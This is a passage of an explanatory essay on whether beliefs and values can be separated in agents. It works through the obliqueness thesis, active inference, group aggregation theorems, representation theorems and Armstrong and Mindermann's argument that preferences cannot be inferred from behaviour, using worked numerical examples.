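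Millikan does not deny that people also have ordinary beliefs and desires, so her account suggests that only some parts of the mind are entangled. Even intentions may not be, because a defender of the factored model can say that a plan to visit Leeds causes a separate belief that one will be there. Her point that two states would waste space makes a single state plausible, but the brain may duplicate plenty of things.

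In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the idea is hard to confine to simple cases. Millikan's account belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a representation's meaning depends on its biological function. If simple representations have both kinds of content, Artiga argues, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that every representation does. The belief about the umbrella would then be in the same class as the hen's call, and the idea would lose one of its main motivations. One could give up teleosemantics and still distinguish signals that lead straight to action from those that have to pass through reasoning. That distinction concerns how an animal works, and biologists could investigate it without settling what the signals mean.

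### The obliqueness thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is roughly that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. This is recombinability on a larger scale, since it separates an agent's goals from everything that makes it good at forming beliefs and planning. A stronger version adds that building an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The opposite extreme is the idea that all agents would arrive at the same goals if they became intelligent enough.

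The obliqueness thesis, which comes from discussions of AI alignment, holds that agents' values change as they think better, but do not all end up the same. On this view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought leaves alone. Part of the case for the thesis is that different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain the same choices. Other parts concern the untidy structure of human brains and the difficulty of building an AI system around separate beliefs and values. Four further arguments concern how thinking affects values.

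No real agent can calculate expected utility over everything it might face. A utility function covering every combination of just 40 goods would need about a trillion numbers. Agents of low intelligence tend to have inconsistent impulses rather than a single utility function. The argument goes that more intelligent agents remove these inconsistencies because they would cost them money. The coherence of an agent's values would then depend on its intelligence.

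Thornley's work on money pumps weakens this argument, since an agent can leave gaps in its preferences without losing anything. Even an agent that has become perfectly coherent may love stamps or hate them. One critic asked why a limited agent should have limited goals, when people constantly want things they have no means of getting. The reply was that an agent must at least be able to understand its goal, so an animal that can't do mathematics will not care about elegant proofs. That seems right, but it rules out only simple agents with sophisticated goals, not the brilliant agents with simple goals that people worry about in discussions of AI.

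Beliefs can change through thought alone, as when someone reasons about mathematics. Before doing any arithmetic on a particular number about 200 digits long, a sensible person might give it a 1 in 460 chance of being prime, because that is how common primes are at that size. On noticing that the last digit is odd, they should raise this to 1 in 230, and on finding that the number is not divisible by three, to about 1 in 150. Logical induction is an algorithm for assigning such probabilities to mathematical statements. Many small programs bet on the statements in a simulated market, a theorem prover settles the bets when it can, and the market prices serve as the probabilities.

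Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. Two logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for such a statement. These probabilities still change as the inductor makes them more consistent with its other beliefs. If a programmer adds a symbol for how good each outcome is, the inductor's opinions about goodness will develop in the same way. Reasoning will constrain them without fully determining them, and nothing in the algorithm will correspond to a fixed set of values.

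But a change in an estimate need not be a change in values. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible may switch charities after redoing the calculations, without changing that goal. Likewise, the programmer could write down a fixed formula for utility and use the inductor only to estimate the result. Supporters of the thesis answer that some of an agent's unprovable beliefs will then function as values, and that attempts to recast logical induction as Bayesian updating from a fixed starting point have failed. This makes it hard to separate out the fixed part of a logical inductor. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because other ways of reasoning under limits may allow a cleaner separation.

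**Changes in concepts.** A utility function has to be about something, and an agent's idea of what exists can change. Suppose a birdwatcher wants to see every bird species in the country and has one left to find. Geneticists then announce that a common gull is really three species. Her old goal doesn't settle whether she now has three birds to find or still one. She could take it to mean whatever species there turn out to be, or the birds on the list she grew up with, and before the announcement there was no difference between the two.

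Some people hope for a general method of translating goals from an old picture of the world into a new one. Translation is easy when the new picture only adds detail to the old one. Supporters of obliqueness point out that physics has not developed that way, and that its concepts often have to be distorted to match earlier ones. One could look for the translation that distorts them least, but someone has to decide how to measure distortion, and that decision looks like another preference. Of the four arguments, this one seems the hardest to fit into the factored model, because the birdwatcher has made no mistake and has learned nothing about which birds she enjoys.

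People also revise their values when they notice that two cases are alike. Someone who cares about hunger at home may decide that distance makes no moral difference, and start to care about hunger abroad. A defender of the factored model can say that this person always cared about hunger in general and has only now seen what follows. That could be true, but a defender could say the same about any change in values. If hearing the same arguments in a different order could have led this person to conclude that people at home come first, they probably didn't have a general concern to begin with.

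One critic maintained that a weak form of orthogonality still holds despite these arguments, because an intelligent agent could in principle come to hold any coherent set of values through some path of learning. Supporters of obliqueness are mostly interested in which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. They also disagree about how closely intelligence and values are related. On a scale where 90 degrees means the two are independent and 0 means they move together, one supporter guessed 3 degrees and a critic guessed 60, but nobody has a way to measure the angle.

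### Goals as expectations

Active inference, an approach that began in neuroscience, combines values and beliefs by expressing both as probabilities. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can change the prediction or act to change the world. Someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can accept that they are cold or put on a jumper. On this view, a goal is an expectation that the agent would rather fulfil than give up.

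In the version that Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, set out, an agent scores each course of action *a* by its expected free energy. For a single decision, the formula is:

*G*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) log [*P*(*s* | *a*) / *P*\*(*s*)] + Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) *H*(*o* | *s*)

Both sums run over the possible states of the world, *s*. *P*(*s* | *a*) is how likely the agent thinks each state is if it takes the action, and *P*\*(*s*) is how likely the state is in the course of events the agent prefers. The sum on the left, called risk, is the gap between the two. *H*(*o* | *s*) is the entropy of what the agent would observe in that state, so the sum on the right, called ambiguity, is high when the agent expects to be unable to tell which state the world is in. The lower the total, the more likely the agent is to take the action. If the probability of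 taking the action is proportional to exp(−*G*), this is the softmax formula again.

Suppose the walker comes home after dark and finds the house keys missing. They are either on the lamplit road or on the dark verge beside it, and the walker has time to search only one. The walker has credence 0.4 that the keys are on the road and 0.6 that they are on the verge.

| State | Predicted if searching the road | Predicted if searching the verge | Preferred |
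|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, keys there | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| On the road, keys elsewhere | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| On the verge, keys there | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| On the verge, keys elsewhere | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The walker has no preference between the two places, but strongly prefers to be where the keys are. Under the lamp it is obvious whether the keys are there, so the ambiguity is zero. On the verge, wet leaves glint like metal, and the walker has an even chance of seeming to see the keys whether or not they are there. The ambiguity there is log 2, or about 0.69.

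*G*(road) = 0.4 log (0.4 / 0.45) + 0.6 log (0.6 / 0.05) + 0 = 1.44

*G*(verge) = 0.6 log (0.6 / 0.45) + 0.4 log (0.4 / 0.05) + 0.69 = 1.70

The walker searches the road 56% of the time, although the keys are probably on the verge. Da Costa and colleagues connect this part of the formula with people's habit of looking for lost keys under the streetlight. A torch would remove the ambiguity, cut the verge's score to 1.00, and make the walker choose the verge 61% of the time. Without a torch, the verge becomes the better choice only when the walker's credence that the keys are there exceeds about 0.66.

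In the formula, the logarithm of a preferred probability behaves like a utility, so being where the keys are is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than being where they are not. *The anatomy of choice*, by Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, derives expected utility, softmax choice and exploration bonuses from an agent's prior beliefs about its own actions. Values and the decision rule therefore appear to be kinds of belief too.

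However, the walker has two probabilities for being where the keys are. The predicted probability is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on where the walker looks, while the preferred probability is 0.9 in total. Only the prediction would be useful for betting. It functions as a belief and the preferred probability functions as a desire, although the theory uses the same notation for both. Da Costa and colleagues themselves describe an agent completely by a prediction model and a preference model. A theorist can make the walker care less about the keys without changing where the walker thinks they are.

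The two models are not entirely independent, because they must agree wherever they overlap. In this example, both use the same account of what the walker would see in each state, so giving the walker a torch changes both models. This limits recombinability only mildly, much as the rule that credences must add up does, and the walker's hopes still do not affect the forecast.

A more radical theory would have only one set of expectations, covering both beliefs and values, with some harder to revise than others. It would then have to explain why someone who badly wants their keys looks carefully for them instead of confidently predicting that they will turn up. The version with two models avoids this problem because it keeps the distinction between beliefs and values.

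Da Costa and colleagues also show that any reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error to earn rewards) can in theory be rewritten as active inference if it meets their assumptions. Active inference is therefore so flexible that describing someone well in its terms is no evidence of entanglement, because an agent with a separate reward function could be described equally well.

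### A person as a coalition

None of these theories explains much about inner conflict. Someone torn between staying late at work and going home seems to contain rival points of view, each with its own aims and its own beliefs about what will happen if it loses. According to the theory of coalitional agency, this is almost literally true. In this theory, an agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and these consist of still smaller ones, down to parts that do little more than pick up a cup.

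Supporters of the entangled view have two objections to expected utility. First, an agent's beliefs and goals draw on the same concepts, so a change in a concept can alter both, as it did for the birdwatcher. Second, people often follow rules of thumb that they learned by trial and error long before they understood why the rules work, and such rules are not clearly either beliefs or goals.

The standard way to combine the parts is to add up their weighted utilities. Suppose one part of a person cares only about hours at work, another cares only about hours with the family, and the person has ten hours to divide between them. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, work gets all ten hours. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and the smallest inducement could move all ten hours to one side. Tossing a coin for the hours would at least be fair, but an expected-utility maximiser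 never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

This example depends on every hour being worth as much as the one before. If each part's utility is the square root of its hours, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give work 6.9 hours and the family 3.1, which looks like an ordinary compromise. The supporters' better argument is that the parts cannot foresee every choice they will face and may gain by exaggerating what they want. Supporters suggest that a coalition needs procedures instead of a formula: an internal betting market for predictions, an auction for control over the next plan, and votes on what to value.

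Even in this design, the whole agent has something like beliefs (the market's prices) and something like goals (the results of the votes), and its parts have beliefs and goals too. So the theory seems to move the factored model to other levels without getting rid of it. One sceptic argued that the parts of a really well-organised coalition become components of a single machine, which acts like an ordinary agent with one set of goals. Supporters largely accept this for ideal agents, but think that realistic agents, including very intelligent ones, fall far short of that ideal.

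A theorem gives reason to doubt that a coalition can have separate beliefs and values. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then maximises expected utility. The group must accept any belief all its members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member, whatever the others think.

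In *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Metschl adapts an example of this problem from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose together between options X and Y, whose results depend on which of two situations they are in. Alice's credence in situation 1 is 0.2, and Bob's is 0.7.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
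| Alice: X | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice: Y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob: X | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob: Y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Average of the two: X | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Average of the two: Y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer Y. But if they average their credences, which gives 0.45 for situation 1, and average their utilities, the group prefers X. Alice likes Y because it suits her in situation 2, which she expects, and Bob likes it because it suits him in situation 1, which he expects. Averaging credences and utilities separately loses this link between each person's utilities and credences. Giving Bob 80% of the weight in both averages would make the group prefer Y, by 5.56 to 5.28, but the theorem implies that no fixed weighting of beliefs will work for every such group.

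In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) reply that a group should not always do what its members all prefer. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. For each man, winning is worth 1, calling it off is worth 0 and dying is worth −5, so a man will fight only if he is more than 83% sure of winning. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They can't both be right, and their agreement seems a poor reason for society to approve of the duel. If society averages the two men's utilities, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins.

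Alice and Bob's agreement is fragile in the same way. If Alice adopted Bob's credences and kept her own utilities, she would prefer X by 7.9 to 2.5, and if Bob adopted Alice's, he would prefer X by 7.6 to 3.4. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require a group to respect its members' unanimous indifference between two options only when the members agree on the probabilities involved. This weaker condition again allows separate averaging, with the group's credences a weighted sum of the members' credences and its utilities a weighted sum of their utilities.

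Taking a weighted sum of credences also has a problem when the group learns something, because the result depends on whether the members update before or after combining their credences. Suppose Alice and Bob get evidence that is twice as likely in situation 1 as in situation 2. If they average their credences and then update, the group's credence in situation 1 is 0.62, but if they update first and then average, it is 0.58. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root gives 0.60 in either order. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that a group can both maximise expected utility and update in the standard Bayesian way if it adds its members' values and multiplies their beliefs like this. Dietrich too has to weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences.

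So a coalition can have separate beliefs and values only if it sometimes overrules a preference that all its members share. That may be hard to accept for a committee. Whether a single person faces the same problem depends on whether their parts really disagree about the facts. If the part that wants to stay late and the part that wants to go home draw on the same memories and share one set of credences, a weighted sum of their utilities never goes against a preference they share.

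## Whether choices can reveal the separate parts

An observer cannot easily tell from a person's choices whether the parts of that person share one set of credences. Anyone's choices fit many combinations of beliefs, values and decision rules, even the choices of someone who has no inner conflicts and makes no mistakes.

### Two walkers who always agree

The walker in the umbrella example has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in a dry day. We can create a second walker by doubling the weight on rain to 0.6, then dividing both weights by their sum, 1.3, so that they add up to 1. This gives credences of 6/13 in rain and 7/13 in a dry day. We then halve the utilities of the two outcomes that involve rain.

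| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker's credences | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Second walker's credences | 6/13 | 7/13 | |
| Carry the umbrella | 3 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 5.4 |

The first walker thinks rain is fairly unlikely but badly wants to avoid a soaking. The second thinks the chance of rain is nearly even but minds a soaking only half as much. Each of the second walker's scores is the first walker's score divided by 1.3, so both rank the options the same way and carry the umbrella.

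Watching them on other mornings doesn't help. The first walker carries the umbrella when their credence in rain is above 0.25, and the second when it is above 0.4. If both see dark clouds, which are twice as likely when rain is coming, their credences rise to 0.46 and 0.63. The second walker's odds on rain are always twice the first walker's. The second walker's threshold, in odds, is also twice the first's, because a credence of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3 and a credence of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. They therefore reach their thresholds at the same moment, whatever the evidence.

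*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that defends the thesis of that name, gives a general formula. Let *P*(*w*) be the agent's credence that the world is in state *w*, and let *U* be the utility of whatever an act leads to in that state. Choose any fact *e*, such as rain, and let [*e*(*w*)] be 1 in states where *e* is true and 0 elsewhere. Then define:

*P*′(*w*) = *P*(*w*) (1 + [*e*(*w*)]) / *Z*

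*U*′ = *U* / (1 + [*e*(*w*)])

*Z* is the number that makes the new credences add up to 1. When we multiply credence by utility, the factor 1 + [*e*(*w*)] cancels, so the expected utility of every act is its old value divided by *Z*. Any other positive factor would cancel in the same way.

The essay presents this argument as weaker than some of its others, and it does seem weak. The formula shows only that choices do not identify the parts. Each of the two walkers could still have definite, separate credences and utilities, just as a rectangle has a length and width that its area doesn't reveal.

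*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an example of the practical problem. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, used to fund malaria prevention, because they thought that research on aligning AI had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. April now thinks the chance is 10%. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001%, but she has come to care about the distant future and now thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at a billion lives in expectation and switch their donations to it, so they donate identically even though April changed her beliefs and Autumn changed her values.

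Such trades are hard to keep up when new evidence arrives. A comment on the same essay gives the example of a founder who finds it more comfortable to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion, though the expected profit is the same. The founder then gets news that is twice as likely if the business will succeed as if it will fail. The accurate credence would rise from 10% to 18%, but the comfortable one rises only from 90% to 95%. It would have to reach 164% to match the correct increase in expected profit. The founder's mistake was to adjust only one prize. In a complete trade, everything else in life, such as the salary from another job, would have to matter 81 times as much if the business fails as if it succeeds. Few people have values like that, so an observer willing to assume that values are fairly ordinary can rule out many of the alternatives.

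### Savage's impossible acts

Savage's theorem seems to avoid the problem, since it assigns an agent exactly one probability function. It can do this because it draws on preferences over every possible act, including acts that no one could perform. Consider two of them:

- **Steady:** the walker is under an umbrella in the rain, whatever the weather.
- **Swap:** the walker is dry with free hands if it rains, and soaked by rain if the day is dry.

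With the first walker's numbers, Steady is worth 6 and Swap is worth 3. With the second walker's, Steady is worth 3 and Swap is worth 4.6. The first walker now prefers Steady and the second prefers Swap, but the choice is between being rained on under a clear sky and staying dry in a downpour without an umbrella, neither of which can happen.

Even these acts do not settle the question if utilities can depend on the state. Suppose the second walker cares half as much about every outcome on rainy days, and values being under an umbrella in the rain at 3 on a rainy day and 6 on a dry one. Steady is then worth 4.6 and Swap 2.3, which are the first walker's scores divided by 1.3, and the two walkers make the same choices among all acts. Savage's axiom P3 does not exclude the second walker, because it requires only that outcomes have the same order in every state, and halving all the utilities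 does not change their order. Savage's probabilities are unique only under the further convention that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, gave axioms for preferences within Savage's framework that allow utility to vary with events, and the probabilities are then no longer unique.

Two observers can apply the theory correctly to the same preferences and still infer different credences, if they treat different currencies as constant in value. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, in an example about maximin-style choice, use two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state of the world. One unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1, and two units in state 2. Suppose a trader is equally keen to win one unit of the first currency in either state. An observer who treats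 that currency as constant concludes that the trader's credence in each state is 0.5. But the trader would be four times as keen to win a unit of the second currency in state 2 as in state 1, so an observer who treats the second currency as constant concludes that the trader's credence in state 2 is 0.8.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, prove that a unique answer is possible without assuming that any prize has a constant value. They imagine acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For the walkers, this would be a machine that makes it rain with a known chance of 0.3. Their own forecasts would no longer matter, so the first walker would carry the umbrella (7.4 against 7.0) and the second would leave it at home (7.0 against 6.5). The test works, but no such machine exists, so an observer can only ask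 people what they would do and trust their answers. An observer willing to trust those answers could also ask the walkers how likely they think rain is.

### Preferences about news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does without impossible acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that in this theory credences, utilities and preferences all apply to the same things, namely propositions. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, then:

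*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*) *U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) *U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp may drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are. In Bolker's version of the theory, one can always divide a proposition further in this way, so utility depends on belief at every level of detail.

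We can still learn something about an agent's credences from her preferences between propositions. Samet and Schmeidler illustrate a closely related theory with Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether it is accepted, returned for revision or rejected. Suppose that two pieces of news, *E* and *F*, would please her equally, and that a third, *H*, would please her more. If she would rather hear "*E* or *H*" than "*F* or *H*", she must think *E* less likely than *F*, because that makes *H* more likely given "*E* or *H*" than given "*F* or *H*". An axiom called impartiality requires this test to have the same result whatever *H* is used, much as Savage's P4 requires bets to have the same result whatever the prize.

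But the test compares only events that are equally good. Bolker proved that an agent's preferences stay the same under any transformation of the form *U*′ = (*aU* + *b*) / (*cU* + *d*), with a matching change in the probabilities and some limits on the four numbers. If we set the utility of learning nothing at zero, the rule becomes:

*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*) (1 + *cU*(*A*))

*U*′(*A*) = *aU*(*A*) / (1 + *cU*(*A*))

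Here *a* is positive, and *c* has to be small enough to keep every probability positive. With *a* at 1 and *c* at 0.2, Eve could be either of these two people:

| | First Eve: credence | First Eve: utility | Second Eve: credence | Second Eve: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.20 | 6 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Revision | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Rejected | 0.50 | −3 | 0.20 | −7.5 |

The two Eves rank every piece of news in the same order, although the first expects rejection and would take it fairly calmly, while the second expects acceptance and dreads rejection. Samet and Schmeidler show that this pattern is general in their theory. Among agents with the same ranking, those with more optimistic credences gain less from moving up to the best outcomes, compared with moving up from the worst.

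This freedom is narrower than in the umbrella example, because the change in an event's probability depends only on how good the event is. An observer can find out whether Eve thinks an acceptance is more likely to come from one editor than from another, but not how likely she thinks an acceptance is, which is the belief that wishful thinking would affect.

If utilities have no upper or lower limit, the freedom disappears and the probabilities are unique, because any value of *c* other than zero would make some probability negative. Broome notes, however, that no one has described in plain terms what such preferences would look like. An observer can also remove the freedom by finding out how Eve would rank the same news under many different acts, such as submitting the paper to other journals. Samet and Schmeidler prove that if these rankings are consistent in certain ways, a single pair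 of credences and utilities fits them all.

Jeffrey's theory also has a well-known fault as a guide to choice, because it treats a person's own acts as evidence about the world. Suppose you and your twin think alike, and each of you must decide separately whether to cooperate or to cheat the other. Cooperating would be welcome evidence that your twin will cooperate too, so the theory gives it a high utility, even though your choice doesn't influence your twin's and you would gain by cheating whatever your twin does. Broome responds by using the theory to judge how good prospects are rather than to make decisions. An observer who wants to infer a person's beliefs and values therefore has to rely either on preferences about acts that could never happen or on preferences that are not quite about what to do.

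### Changing the rule as well

The trade can also involve the decision rule. In an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, an agent's credences are not probabilities at all. Each is nine times the ordinary probability plus one, so the first walker's credences become 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in a dry day. For each state, this agent multiplies the credence by the utility, subtracts the utility, and then adds up the results:

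carry: (3.7 × 6 − 6) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 66.6

leave: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63.0

These are nine times the original scores, so the choice is the same. Zynda's example seems to cast doubt on the idea that rational people have probabilities in their heads, since another set of numbers accounts for their choices equally well.

In his draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott compares six combinations of credences, utilities and decision rules that produce the same preferences, and asks which of them describe the same psychology. The table applies the six combinations to the umbrella example.

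| Package | Credences in rain and no rain | What else changes | Who counts it as equivalent to the ordinary package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 and 0.7 | nothing | everyone |
| Scaled | 3 and 7 | nothing | scalar realists, structural realists, constructivists |
| Zynda's | 3.7 and 7.3 | the rule subtracts each utility | structural realists, constructivists |
| Exponential | 2.0 and 5.0 | the rule raises credences to the power of the utilities and multiplies | structural realists, constructivists |
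| Rank-dependent | 0.09 and 0.49 | an attitude to risk, which takes square roots of credences | constructivists |
| State-dependent | 6/13 and 7/13 | utilities are half as large in rain | constructivists |

Constructivists think credences are only a way of describing preferences, so they consider all six packages equivalent. Realists think credences help to cause preferences, but they disagree with each other about which features of the numbers matter. Numerical realists think only one set of numbers is correct, while scalar realists think multiplying every credence by ten just changes the unit, like switching from metres to centimetres.

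Elliott defends structural realism, which goes further. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. Someone who recorded every distance *x* as 10 to the power *x* would have to write this law differently, but it would describe the same springs. Similarly, two packages describe the same psychology if a fixed rule converts each credence into its counterpart, another does the same for utilities, and the parts can still vary independently. Zynda's package meets this condition, because every probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1. The state-dependent package doesn't, because an outcome worth 10 would have to become 5 in the rain and stay at 10 on a dry day, and no fixed rule can convert the same number into two different ones. The rank-dependent package adds a new part, so on the usual reading it describes someone with a taste for risk, whereas the ordinary walker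 is neutral about risk.

This seems the right way to sort the cases. If so, Zynda's example is no more worrying than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, while the two walkers with umbrellas really do differ. But no preference between acts can reveal that difference, so realists need other evidence for it.

### Defining beliefs by choices

Constructivists define a person's credences and utilities as whatever numbers a representation theorem produces from that person's preferences, so they need no other evidence. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, reply that being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't make it so, just as representing a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires doesn't make it one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his own preferences. The theorem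 would assign Holmes the same numbers as before, although his beliefs and desires had completely changed.

Meacham and Weisberg present defenders of the definition with a dilemma. If the definition is a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it. The theorems apply only to preferences that obey the axioms, and people's preferences often don't. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Saying that people *roughly* maximise expected utility doesn't help much, since prospect theory and similar models are more accurate. It also doesn't help to say that the numbers would be right for people who did obey the axioms, because nobody has studied such people, and they might reach their preferences by an entirely different route.

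If the definition is only a stipulation, evidence cannot refute it, but the words no longer have their usual meaning. Most people would have no credences at all. Anyone who did have them would maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the malt whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits an agent who disapproves of whisky, so he has done nothing irrational if all that matters is whether some set of numbers fits his behaviour.

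These arguments against the definition are convincing. A constructivist can still use the numbers to summarise someone's choices, as long as nobody mistakes the summary for the person's state of mind. The arguments also suggest that realists can look for evidence beyond choices between options, because beliefs affect much else, including emotions, and are affected by perception and memory. If a walker tells people that it will probably rain, and is surprised when it doesn't, that is evidence of a high credence in rain, whether or not the walker takes the umbrella.

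### When people make mistakes

Using this wider evidence means assuming that what people say and do is a fair guide to what they think. Armstrong and Mindermann's work on inferring preferences shows how much depends on such assumptions. In their model, a planner turns a person's reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person will do in every situation. Talking is a kind of action, so a policy could include the person's answer to any question an observer might ask.

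Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can lead to any policy, given the right planner. They prove it in one step, using a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the chosen policy. This planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function we give it.

A planner that ignores its own goals sounds like a cheat, and one would hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, using three "degenerate" pairs:

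- **Indifferent planner, no reward.** The walker wants nothing and carries the umbrella by rote.
- **Greedy planner, reward for the behaviour itself.** Each act the walker performs is worth 1 to them and every alternative is worth 0. The walker always picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and so never makes a mistake.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for the behaviour itself.** Each act the walker performs is worth −1 and every alternative is worth 0. The walker always picks the worst.

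The measure of simplicity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for the walker's complete policy is a million characters long. If we have a program for a planner and reward function that fit the walker, we can turn it into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no program for such a pair can be much shorter than a million characters. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so its program is about as short as possible.

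A sensible account of the walker is probably longer, because it has to say which acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture supported by examples, but they prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the same reward function with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses it back. The second pair is only slightly longer, and it describes a walker who wants to get soaked but chooses acts that prevent it.

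All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right answer a very short description. Other measures of simplicity don't help. Counting the program's running time leaves the degenerate pairs nearly as good as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then use one degenerate pair for some situations and another for the rest.

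Guessing cautiously does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that if an assistant has no idea what someone wants, any policy it follows is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

### What a normative assumption adds

An experiment on anchoring makes the problem less abstract. Researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Suppose that a simplified student would normally pay $25 for a cordless keyboard, give or take some random noise, but after thinking about the number *s* offers on average:

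¾ × $25 + ¼ × *s*

A student whose digits are 80 then offers $38.75 on average, and one whose digits are 10 offers $21.25. Noise around $25 might explain a few of these offers, but becomes less and less believable as they accumulate. Two explanations remain. The keyboard may be worth $25 to the student, whose planner gives a weight of one quarter to any number the student has just thought about. Or the student may have no bias, and the keyboard may really be worth ¾ × $25 + ¼ × *s* to someone who has just thought about *s*. Both explanations predict the same offers. They are also equally complex, because the same formula appears in the planner in one and in the reward function in the other.

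Almost everyone would choose the explanation with the bias, because they assume that what a keyboard is worth to someone does not depend on an unrelated number. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as a mistake and no observation of behaviour could establish it. With this one assumption, the observer can work out from the data that the keyboard is worth $25 and that the number gets a weight of one quarter.

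Even here, the assumption might fail if *s* were the price on the keyboard's label, since a higher price could indicate better quality and make it sensible to pay more. In other cases people disagree about which assumption to make. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An economist who wants to infer a person's attitude to risk from those choices has to take a side, as in preference purification.

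Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree with each other. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. This is encouraging for defenders of the factored model, since it suggests that a fairly small set of shared assumptions might be enough to separate the parts. But agreement doesn't make the assumptions true, because people could all be using the same convenient fiction about one another.

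Knowing how someone reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in the hand, a choice that is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

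If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to tell the two versions of her apart. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if the estimate is above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if the estimate is below one half. Even then, the observer has to assume that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and in a human brain the variables have no labels.

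## Whether the list of corrections keeps growing

Even if an observer can't identify the parts of an agent from its choices, we can still ask how well the factored model has coped with evidence about behaviour. Critics think it has coped badly, and their argument has three steps:

1. Researchers keep finding behaviour that the model gets wrong, and each time they add a parameter or a mechanism.
2. A model that can absorb any finding in this way explains none of them.
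3. So the starting model is probably wrong.

### Epicycles and repairs

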